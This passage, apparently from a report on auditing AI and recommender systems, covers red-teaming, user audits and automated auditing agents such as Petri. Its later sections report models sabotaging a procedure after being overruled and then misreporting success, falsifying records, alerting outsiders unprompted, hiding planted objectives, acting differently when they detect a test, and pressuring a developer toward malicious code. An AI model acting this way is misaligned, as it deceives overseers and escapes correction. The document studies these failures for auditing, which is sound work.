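- **Parameter-dependent:** The rule is visible, but X can change its values when the system runs. By default, a post from an account the viewer doesn't follow keeps 75% of its score, but X may use another figure.
- **Interface only:** The code calls a service that is not in the release. Grok, X's language model, labels posts as spam or low quality, for example, but the release doesn't include its instructions or define the labels.
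- **Opaque:** The release contains only a name. One example is a table of "evergreen" posts, which can qualify for extra routes into recommendations. Nothing in the release explains how a post gets into the table.

They found 13 dead ends, which affect the most important decisions. X's ranking model predicts how likely a viewer is to like, reply to or repost a post, and the system combines such predictions into a score. The release sets all 30 weights for combining them to 0.0 by default. An auditor can therefore see which kinds of behaviour the system predicts, but not which of them raise a post's score.

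The treatment of paying users is similarly unclear. In the 2023 code, a paid blue checkmark multiplied a post's score by four for the author's followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 system no longer uses these multipliers, but its ranking model still takes the author's checkmark status as an input. The release does not include that model, so outsiders cannot tell whether a checkmark raises a post's score, lowers it or makes little difference.

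Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it for ranking. They could not determine whether any unpublished system uses it for advertising or for building user profiles.

The release still contains old code that the 2025 timeline never uses, including 36 references to settings that are no longer defined. These references looked like further dead ends until the researchers checked and found that the current system could not reach them. Without that check, they would have reported obsolete mechanisms as part of the 2025 timeline.

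All the researchers' findings concern the published code. They could not tell which parts were running on X, what settings X used, how often any rule took effect or how it changed what people saw. Outsiders also cannot confirm that a company runs the code it publishes. In 2023, X's chief executive said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the public version had received only two substantial updates by the time of the audit. The researchers did not examine a separate, rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

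Their list of dead ends still helps researchers decide what to ask for. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers the right to request data that platforms don't publish. They could ask X for the 30 weights it actually uses, or for the scores of matched posts with and without a checkmark. Even complete code might not be enough to check Grok's labels, since the model may label the same post differently the next time.

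A code review can also miss harms that nobody programmed. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (2025) points out that programmers rarely write discrimination into the code, but it can emerge when a system learns from data. In the self-harm scenario, TikTok's code might show that the feed responds to how long a user spends on each video, but auditors would still need to see the recommendations.

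### Control and realism

Tightly controlled tests let auditors identify a cause more confidently, but they may resemble real use less. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked language models to screen candidates and told them not to discriminate. The models showed little bias in a simple test. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points.

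A tightly controlled test can also be easy for a model to recognise. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. In some, they asked a model to rank four applications identical except for the names, and the models always ranked them equally. When the researchers later asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They did so just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have been reacting to the identical text and not to race.

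The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models identified a fairness test only 2% of the time. Neither this method nor tests of single applications found a difference by race that remained statistically significant after correction. However, being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by at least as much as any racial difference the researchers measured.

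Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting differences of known size in the triage rankings. They measured a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably detect differences of 0.10 or less. They also caught an error of their own. A change in the wording of the instructions seemed to disadvantage Black applicants because the two groups had received applications of different quality. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared the same applications.

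None of these CV studies tested a hiring tool an employer was using. To do that, auditors would have to write matched CVs for each type of job, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) notes that repeating this whenever a company retrains its model is expensive.

For the TikTok scenario, it seems best to use sock puppets to test whether lingering on sad videos leads to more self-harm content, then use donated data to check whether the same happens to real users. If the sock puppets get many self-harm videos and the donors get almost none, the scripted behaviour may be unrealistic, or the donors may not include the people at risk.

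A company can run experiments that are both controlled and realistic, because it can run them on its own users. When Twitter introduced a timeline ordered by an algorithm in 2016, it kept a control group of users on the old one. Bekavac and Mayer note that when Twitter's researchers later compared the two groups, they found that the algorithm had boosted the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Twitter's researchers could not explain why. Outside researchers then scraped posts and found that people interacted more with those from right-wing politicians, perhaps partly to mock them.

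## Finding unlisted risks with users and red teams

Test accounts and paired CVs are useful only once somebody suspects a particular problem. To find problems that nobody has listed, auditors can learn from the system's everyday users or ask a red team to try to make it fail. They can also have AI models do some of the searching.

### Why experts miss some harms

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a product team that spent months looking for racial and gender bias in image-captioning software. The team learned of many other faults only after release, such as captions that called mosques and synagogues "churches".

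Some harms appear only when people use a system in ways its developers did not expect. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter, began posting racist and misogynistic messages within 24 hours of its release. Other harms are visible from the start, but only to people with the right background. For example, an engineer who has never been inside a mosque may not notice when a system gives a photo of one the wrong caption.

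Experts can only partly imagine other people's experiences. Deng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, interviewed 12 practitioners from nine technology companies who had involved users in audits. One practitioner's team had invented characters to represent the people its recommender system affected, then realised the characters reflected only what the team already believed.

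Unlisted risks are harder to find in personalised systems. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that arise from how each person uses the system. For example, a chatbot that remembers months of conversations with a lonely user may give them advice that an auditor with a new account would not see.

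### How users audit the systems they use

Shen and colleagues call it "everyday algorithm auditing" when users notice harmful behaviour during ordinary use of a system and investigate it. They divide the process into four phases: someone notices a problem, tells others, tests possible explanations with them, and ideally gets the company to fix it.

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague on a video call. Twitter's software, which cropped large pictures to make previews, showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the sides of the picture and got the same result. Another user made a long image with Barack Obama at one end and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at the other, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. When somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might explain the result, a user swapped the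 ties, and McConnell still appeared. The users had no formal plan, but they were changing one thing at a time, as in a paired-input test. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 17,984 tweets from this audit and three others. They read and classified 1,800 and trained software to label the rest. Some tweets proposed explanations, and others supplied evidence, spread the news or put it in a wider context. A fifth group, called "escalation", mainly expressed emotion and added little evidence. But escalation and spreading the news seemed especially important in getting companies and governments to respond. Twitter stopped using the cropping algorithm in May 2021.

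However, public attention is a poor guide to which complaints are right. In January 2019 a user had pointed out that the same software cropped the heads off two women in a picture but not those of two men, but few people joined in and little came of it. On the review site Yelp, business owners suspected the company of hiding good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. Their campaign led to many lawsuits and wide publicity, but they never proved the bias. Guests on Booking.com, by contrast, found a fault that anyone could check. If they gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category, the site reported a score of 2.5 out of 10. The site gave them no way to discuss this with one another, and it got little publicity, though Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum to 1. A company that investigates only the complaints that spread would miss problems like this one.

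Everyday audits also begin after the system has reached the public. To use the same knowledge earlier, a developer has to invite people in.

### Asking users to look for harm

In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that helps ordinary people audit image generators. It shows the results of two prompts side by side, keeps a history and offers examples from earlier expert audits. A user who finds a problem reports what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like.

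In the main study, 45 students at an American university spent 40 minutes using the tool to examine the image generator Stable Diffusion. They submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures of "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

The students' search was still fairly narrow. Of the labels they chose for affected groups, 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Students who looked at more of the expert examples reported more harms per prompt, but many of their reports were close variations on the examples. The examples seem to have helped students get started while steering them towards risks that experts already knew about.

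The researchers then asked 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers could understand why the student considered the result harmful. In a few cases, the whole research team understood a report but most of the checkers did not. The researchers suspect that these students belonged to groups that few of the checkers belonged to. If so, a developer who kept only the reports most people agreed with would discard some of the reports it most needed.

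Ten industry practitioners who reviewed the tool and the reports found them useful. But the study had no comparison group working without the tool, so we can't tell how many extra harms the tool helped students find. Stable Diffusion was already public, so the study did not test whether such reports would lead a company to fix a product before launch.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool for professional red teams. Eleven industry practitioners used it to describe an imaginary user and work with an AI model to develop tests from that person's point of view. They said the suggestions led them in directions they would not have thought of, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. The researchers acknowledge that automated personas only approximate the views of real people.

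*Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) points out that researchers who involve users in audits have often neglected young people, who could be especially helpful with an app such as TikTok.

### What stops companies from doing this

Companies can involve users in finding problems before release. One of 12 practitioners interviewed in 2023 had led the building of a website where people could try an unfinished chatbot and report problems. But all 12 had trouble recruiting the right people. One American team with few Asian employees needed Japanese and Korean users to judge possibly offensive names for the sea between their countries, and struggled to find them.

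Deciding how to pay people is also difficult. If a company pays for each report, it underpays people who search carefully and find little. The students using WeAudit tried an average of five sets of prompts for each report they submitted. If the company pays for time, some people may only pretend to search.

Users who get too little instruction may submit reports that the company can't act on, but too much instruction may lead them to overlook the same risks the company does.

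Other obstacles come from inside the company. All 12 practitioners said they needed numbers to persuade colleagues, but a serious problem may appear in only one user's report. When one practitioner offered a manager "a complex story" instead of a percentage, the manager called it distracting and counterproductive. Half of the practitioners worried about bad publicity, and one had seen users post a model's worst answers on social media instead of reporting them to the company. Another said that complaints from a large group at a major research institute would take priority over a community college student's complaint because the group had more "yelling power".

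Deng and colleagues spoke only to people who had already tried to involve users. Companies that have never tried may face greater obstacles or not be interested.

### How a red team works

A red team begins with a brief that sets out what counts as a failure and which parts of the system to attack. In *STAR*, a study from Google and Google DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) used a computer to write a different brief for each conversation. Each brief could specify a rule to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate and which demographic group to target, but the red-teamer chose the topic.

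The organisers then recruit people who suit the brief. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, wanted to find out whether chatbots would repeat the South Korean stereotype that graduates of universities outside Seoul are inferior. They advertised for people who had experienced this prejudice. Of the 117 who responded, they excluded seven who showed signs of trauma and selected 20.

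An attack budget limits the time or number of attempts testers get. Kim and colleagues gave each participant 45 minutes, which 14 of the 20 considered too short. The budget belongs in the audit record because the number of failures a team finds depends on it. Weidinger and colleagues paid people for their time, so they had no reason to rush.

The team logs each attempt, including those that fail. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study recorded which chatbot they used, the whole conversation, the stereotype involved, and how harmful they thought the answer was and why. They also marked the passage they based their rating on.

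Next, people label the results. In the Google study, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate rating. The researchers kept all three ratings so that later readers could see what the raters disagreed about.

The last step is triage, in which the team groups duplicates and decides which failures to confirm first. Some practitioners who read the WeAudit reports wanted users to rate the severity of each harm. Several also thought problems that surprised other users deserved early attention.

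Red-teaming can hurt the people who do it. Kim and colleagues offered participants a break, a debriefing and free counselling, and let them stop at any time. Even so, distress rose sharply during the task, and five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend further support. Participants also came away believing, more than they had before, that others view their group unfavourably, though many valued the chance to protect it.

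### How the team and its instructions affect what it finds

Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference between a group's members and outsiders in their success at provoking a chatbot into insulting that group. As part of a study of 8,360 conversations by 225 red-teamers, they assigned half of the attacks concerning each group to its own members and half to outsiders.

Group membership made more difference to the labelling. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of the relevant conversations, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. A team that can recruit only a few people from an affected group might therefore do better to have them judge the results than carry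 out the attacks.

Kim and colleagues' participants drew on their own lives when planning attacks. One, a private tutor, based a scenario on how parents choose tutors. The participants rated 52 of their 82 attempts as successful. But no outsiders took part, so the study can't show whether other people would have found the same failures.

Instructions can change the search even more. Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with those from two earlier exercises that gave people more freedom, one run by Anthropic and one at the hacking conference DEF CON. They also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged for bad chatbot behavior. Software sorted samples from all four sources into 20 groups by subject. The table gives the share of each sample that fell into five of these groups, calculated from the researchers' counts.

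| Subject | Google study | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25.5% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1.0% | 21.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Account passwords and security; stories | 0.3% | 0.2% | 12.3% | 2.6% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 13.5% |

People with open-ended instructions concentrated on different subjects, perhaps because those were familiar or easy to attack, but they did not search more widely. The Google team's detailed briefs mostly led people to the subjects the researchers wanted them to explore.

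The last column is more worrying, because none of the three red teams spent much time on the subjects users flagged most. The comparison is rough, since the conversations came from different systems and their style may have affected the software's results. Users may also have flagged answers that were useless but harmless. Still, an auditor who relied on any one of these red teams could have missed a lot of bad advice.

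A reader needs to know who was on a red team and what it was asked to do. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of published exercises, found no standard for disclosing these details.

### Estimating how many risks remain

A practitioner interviewed in 2023 asked how many user reports are enough, and when a company can stop. Auditors can get a rough answer by having two teams search separately and seeing how much their findings overlap.

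As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that team A finds 20 risks in a chatbot and team B finds 15, with 10 in common. Together they know of 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 risks. Team A found 10 of team B's 15 risks, or two-thirds. If team A also found two-thirds of all the risks that exist, its 20 risks are two-thirds of the total:

**estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30**

About five risks would then remain unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next. Software engineers have long used this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects an inspection has missed. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a version for small samples, which adds 1 to each of the three counts and subtracts 1 from the result. Here it gives 21 × 16 ÷ 11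 − 1, or about 29.5 risks in total.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. In practice, both teams are likely to notice the same obvious risks. Suppose the chatbot has 100 risks, 10 obvious and 90 obscure. Both teams find all the obvious ones. Team A also finds 10 obscure risks and team B finds five, with none in common. The teams have again found 20 and 15 risks with 10 in common, so the estimate is still 30, but 75 risks remain unfound rather than the estimated five.

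Tests on software suggest this is a serious problem. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. Extra teams help because they can reveal whether two other teams tend to find the same things. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that account for some bugs being harder to find than others.

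The estimate can also be too high. If the two teams describe the same risks in different words and the auditors recognise only five of the 10 matches, the estimate doubles to 60. Giving the teams very different briefs can also raise the estimate, because they will find fewer of the same risks even if they search well.

A small overlap is still a useful warning. If the teams had shared only three risks, the estimate would have been 100, giving the auditors good reason to keep looking. A large overlap is much less useful as reassurance, since the teams may just think alike. The estimate also counts a minor annoyance and a fatal error equally, so auditors can't use it to decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

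### Are the results too haphazard to use?

Open-ended searches are unrepresentative and hard to repeat. The 52 successes in 82 attempts, for example, do not mean that a chatbot gives a harmful answer in 63% of ordinary conversations. A second team with the same brief might also find different failures.

But an unusual conversation can give auditors a hypothesis to test. Latanya Sweeney began studying Google's advertisements after a search for her own name produced one suggesting that she had an arrest record. Joy Buolamwini found that face-analysis software did not detect her face unless she wore a white mask, then measured how accurate several commercial systems were for people of different genders and skin tones. After the complaints about Twitter's cropping, researchers measured how the software treated different racial and gender groups.

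This reply doesn't remove the bias in the search, because people only test hypotheses that someone has thought of. Auditors can reduce that bias by splitting their budget between detailed briefs and free exploration, and by checking both against complaints from real users. *Reality Check* (2025) recommends combining red-teaming with field tests, in which people use the system normally, to learn whether the same failures occur and whether new ones appear.

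## Finding unlisted risks with automated auditing agents

An auditing agent such as Petri can hold thousands of conversations, so it can try more things than a human red team can. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025, and both the company and the UK AI Security Institute have used it to test new models.

### How Petri works

A Petri audit uses three AI models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays the people and software that the target deals with, and the judge scores the conversation afterwards. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the process using a test of how a chatbot treats someone in a mental health crisis:

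1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test. This one tells the auditor to play a user who is near the start of a manic episode without realising it, and to try to get the target to support the user's destructive plans.
2. The auditor sets up the scenario. It writes the target's background instructions and the user's first message. The user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada.
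3. The target replies, and the auditor writes the next message. If the target uses a tool, such as an email account, the auditor makes up the result. No real software runs, so no real email goes out.
4. If the target urges caution, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try a softer approach, such as asking for help with a spontaneous road trip. The target has no memory of the abandoned version, but the auditor does.
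5. When the conversation ends, the judge scores it from 1 to 10 for each of a list of behaviours, such as sycophancy, and cites the messages that support each score.
6. Researchers read the transcripts that look most worrying.

People need to read the transcripts because a score can be misleading. If the auditor removes every sign of mania from the user's message, a target that helps plan the road trip has done nothing wrong. The judge also scores the audit itself, including whether the scenario was plausible and whether the auditor carried it out properly. Meridian Labs advises researchers to check those scores before trusting the others.

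Petri's search is limited because people write the seeds and choose which behaviours to score. But nobody scripts the target's replies, and some are surprising. In Anthropic's first tests, several models working in fictional companies tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. A researcher who counted only reports of real crimes would have missed this.

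### Changes since the first release

The first version came with 111 seeds, which Anthropic tried on 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more in January, on subjects such as AI agents colluding with one another. It also added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back for rewriting any that seem unrealistic.

Petri 3.0 followed in May. It lets researchers change the auditor and the target separately, and use Bloom, Anthropic's tool for measuring a single behaviour, within Petri. An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software that customers use, such as the coding agent Claude Code, so the target has its normal instructions and tools.

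*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI. Anthropic said the move would help people see the results as neutral. Its first comparison had ranked its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the least misaligned, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with the UK AI Security Institute's red team. This version has more than 170 seeds and 38 scored behaviours, and a full audit usually takes a few hours.

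### Failures found with Petri

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to explore situations where an AI agent's failure could do serious damage. They wrote the scenarios, ran them on models from six developers and read the transcripts.

In one scenario, an AI company wants to remove a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which runs the experiment, has objected that the model could then no longer withdraw its consent, but the project leader has overruled it. In one transcript, Gemini secretly replaced a file so that the procedure would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project leader asked directly about changes missing from the report.

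In another scenario, the founder of a failed company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help close it down. GPT-5.5 sent investors a figure that the company's lawyer had not approved, and removed the record of a $35,000 payment to the founder. It refused only when the founder asked it to falsify the minutes of a board meeting.

The researchers ran the first scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 runs and openly in eight. Only one other model interfered secretly, and only once. But Lynch and colleagues warn against using these figures to rank models. They had refined the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and one Claude model, so another version might have provoked different models. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for Gemini 3.1 Pro's true rate of secret interference runs from about 34% to 74%.

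### Testing the auditors

If Petri finds nothing wrong with a model, the model may be safe or the search may have been poor. To test the search, researchers plant a flaw in a model and count how often auditors who don't know what the flaw is fail to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a form of reward hacking and conceal that objective. Three of the four teams of human auditors found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This shows that people can uncover a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they would succeed. The teams also couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. A team that included some of the same researchers later gave the model to AI agents, which can start each attempt with no knowledge of previous ones.

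Sheshadri and colleagues extended this idea to 14 flawed behaviours, including flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and quietly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour in four copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, using a different combination of training methods for each copy. They also trained the resulting 56 models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

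An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each model. At the end of each run, the agent had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and another AI model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set. The table gives the results for some of the tools the agent could use in addition to ordinary chat.

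| Tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | The agent sends messages and reads the replies | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | The target continues many pieces of plain text instead of answering as a chatbot | 58.0% |
| User simulation, with a helper model | The target writes what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | The target has to continue replies whose first words the helper has written | 51.6% |
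| Petri summaries | The agent can read about 50 conversations that Petri has already held with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the agent failed in 42% of runs. In a real audit, somebody would have to check all ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark also had a planted flaw, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model without one.

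Tools that examine a model's internals generally did worse than the best black-box tools. On the group of models that were easiest to audit, five internals-based tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the other models, they made little difference or slightly lowered it. They still helped in some cases. One model had a hidden bias against regulating AI, which the agent found in one of 16 runs using chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. The autoencoder had detected concepts related to AI regulation, which led the agent to ask about the subject. But two of the black-box tools in the table succeeded in 15 of the 16 runs.

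The Petri summaries changed which flaws the agent found. With them, the agent identified models that gave in to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it identified models that withheld information to protect animals in only 37 runs, compared with 60 with chat alone. Most of the seeds in that early version of Petri concerned dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and few would have led to a conversation about a topic such as pest control.

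### Why good tools may not help an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues first checked whether a tool's output contained useful clues, then whether the tool helped the agent find the flaw. Some tools produced useful clues but gave the agent little help. The researchers suggest three reasons.

The agent may not use the tool enough. It never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The tool became useful only when a helper model wrote many different openings, ran them all and gave the agent the results. Without a helper, none of the first three tools in the table did better than ordinary chat.

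A tool can also distract the agent. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual, and half the time it followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering instead often made models confess to faults they didn't have.

The agent may misinterpret good evidence. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. A human auditor could make the same mistake, though a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make it less often.

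An auditor choosing a tool should therefore test it with whoever will use it. Otherwise, a company could buy an impressive interpretability tool and find fewer risks than it would by sending the system a wider variety of messages.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

In January 2026 Anthropic tested the audit it runs before releasing a model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or damaging code. They did not train the models to hide the sabotage. They also prepared two benign models for comparison, which AuditBench had lacked.

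Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Petri's summary report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The judge had usually flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but these transcripts were lost among thousands of others, many of which showed minor misbehaviour. Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Scores for "bizarre" behaviour were especially helpful, which suggests that auditors looking for unlisted risks should include a broad category for anything strange.

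The test was difficult in one way, because even the benign models misbehaved more than the version of Claude that customers were using. If the benign models had behaved as well as that version, the average scores would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. The test was easy in other ways, because Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage and one saboteur's written reasoning mentioned its "hidden goal". The researchers suggest repeating the test with models that do subtly bad work, conceal their aims or recognise when they are being audited.

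### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training on one behaviour can leave clear traces inside a model, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. An auditor's guess about a planted flaw can also be checked against a one-line description, but a natural flaw may be hard to describe even after someone has seen it.

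The way researchers plant a flaw can also favour certain tools. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, and the other half from example conversations. Text completion with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents, perhaps because a model asked to continue plain text tends to repeat the kind of text it learned from. It helped much less with models trained on conversations. A developer is unlikely to have written documents describing a flaw it doesn't know about, so the tool may be less useful in a real audit than its 58.0% suggests.

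However, natural flaws can be easier to find if nobody has trained the model to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained to conceal their behaviour were harder to audit, especially when the training was more thorough. Lynch and colleagues knew of no such training for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which admitted its sabotage when asked directly.

For these reasons, a success rate of 58.0% doesn't mean that auditors will find 58% of the natural flaws in a new model. Planted flaws are better suited to comparing tools. Even for comparisons, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend using models trained in many different ways, because a tool that works well on one kind of model can fail on another. Failures like Gemini's are natural, but researchers who find them don't know which others they missed.

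### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a problem for all these methods because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts. In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to one tester, "I think you're testing me". Fortune (2025) reported that such remarks appeared in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment of the model.

Counting remarks like this gives a minimum, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, therefore used a measure called the realism win rate. They show an AI judge an audit transcript next to a transcript of real use, and ask which is the test. The win rate is the share of these pairs in which the judge picks the wrong one. For example, if an audit is compared with 25 real transcripts and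 fools the judge eight times:

**realism win rate = 8 ÷ 25 = 32%**

A judge who couldn't tell the difference at all would be wrong about 50% of the time.

The researchers tried this on programming tasks that included a test no honest solution could pass, to see whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat. When Petri generated everything itself, the average win rate was 4.6%. It rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code from working projects. Claude's rate of cheating did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about that model on those tasks, but the researchers note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it isn't being tested.

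Real materials helped much less when the situation was suspicious. When the scenario let a model prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials brought it to 19.3%. Claude also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they involved harmful requests. Auditors can remove clumsy details from a scenario, but making an extreme situation ordinary would change what they are testing.

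### More realistic audits

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor write several versions of each message. A copy of the target criticised them, and the auditor used the version that the copy rated most realistic. The win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Kissane and colleagues, who used different scenarios and a different judge, but they show that some models could almost always tell an audit from real use when shown the two side by side.

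Here, greater realism did change what the auditors found, which shows that unrealistic tests can hide some risks and exaggerate others. Sonnet 4.6 had refused obviously harmful requests, but it went along more often when the harm was part of routine work and built up gradually. GPT-5.5 became less likely to take drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, because the more realistic scenarios contained less provocation.

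Realism also has drawbacks. The more realistic audits drifted further from their seeds, so some no longer tested quite what the researchers had intended. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing for longer audits with more attempts, they provoked worse behaviour, though in less realistic conversations. Some models also overlooked the opportunity to misbehave when Anthropic made Petri's scenarios subtler in January. A low score in such a case is weak evidence of what a model would have done if it had noticed the opportunity.

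Another approach is to start the audit from a real conversation. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has an auditor continue public transcripts of harmless coding sessions, although the auditor still has to invent the rest of the conversation.

### Evaluation awareness in late 2026

Developers report the results of these audits in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that rates of evaluation awareness were significant and that the model did not always mention it. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), by November the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported that in 43% of audit transcripts, tools for reading the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made.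 The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%. These figures can't be compared with the 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which counted only awareness the model put into words.

The writer's main complaint is that the card doesn't show how awareness changed the model's behaviour. If Mythos 5.2 behaved better in those transcripts because it suspected a test, the audit underestimates the risk. But a model might also take a strange action because it believes nothing in the scenario is real, in which case the audit overestimates the risk.

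A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. Telling a model about a test is also different from leaving it to notice. But if a clumsy scenario had the same effect as that line, an auditor would measure about a fifth of the true rate.

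The developer and outside testers can also disagree about what a good result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better, which could be due to improved training or awareness of the test. During the institute's evaluation, Mythos 5 had used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Petri's invented tools prevent this kind of accident, but they can also help a model recognize that it is being tested.

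## Deciding whether a finding is real and how serious it is

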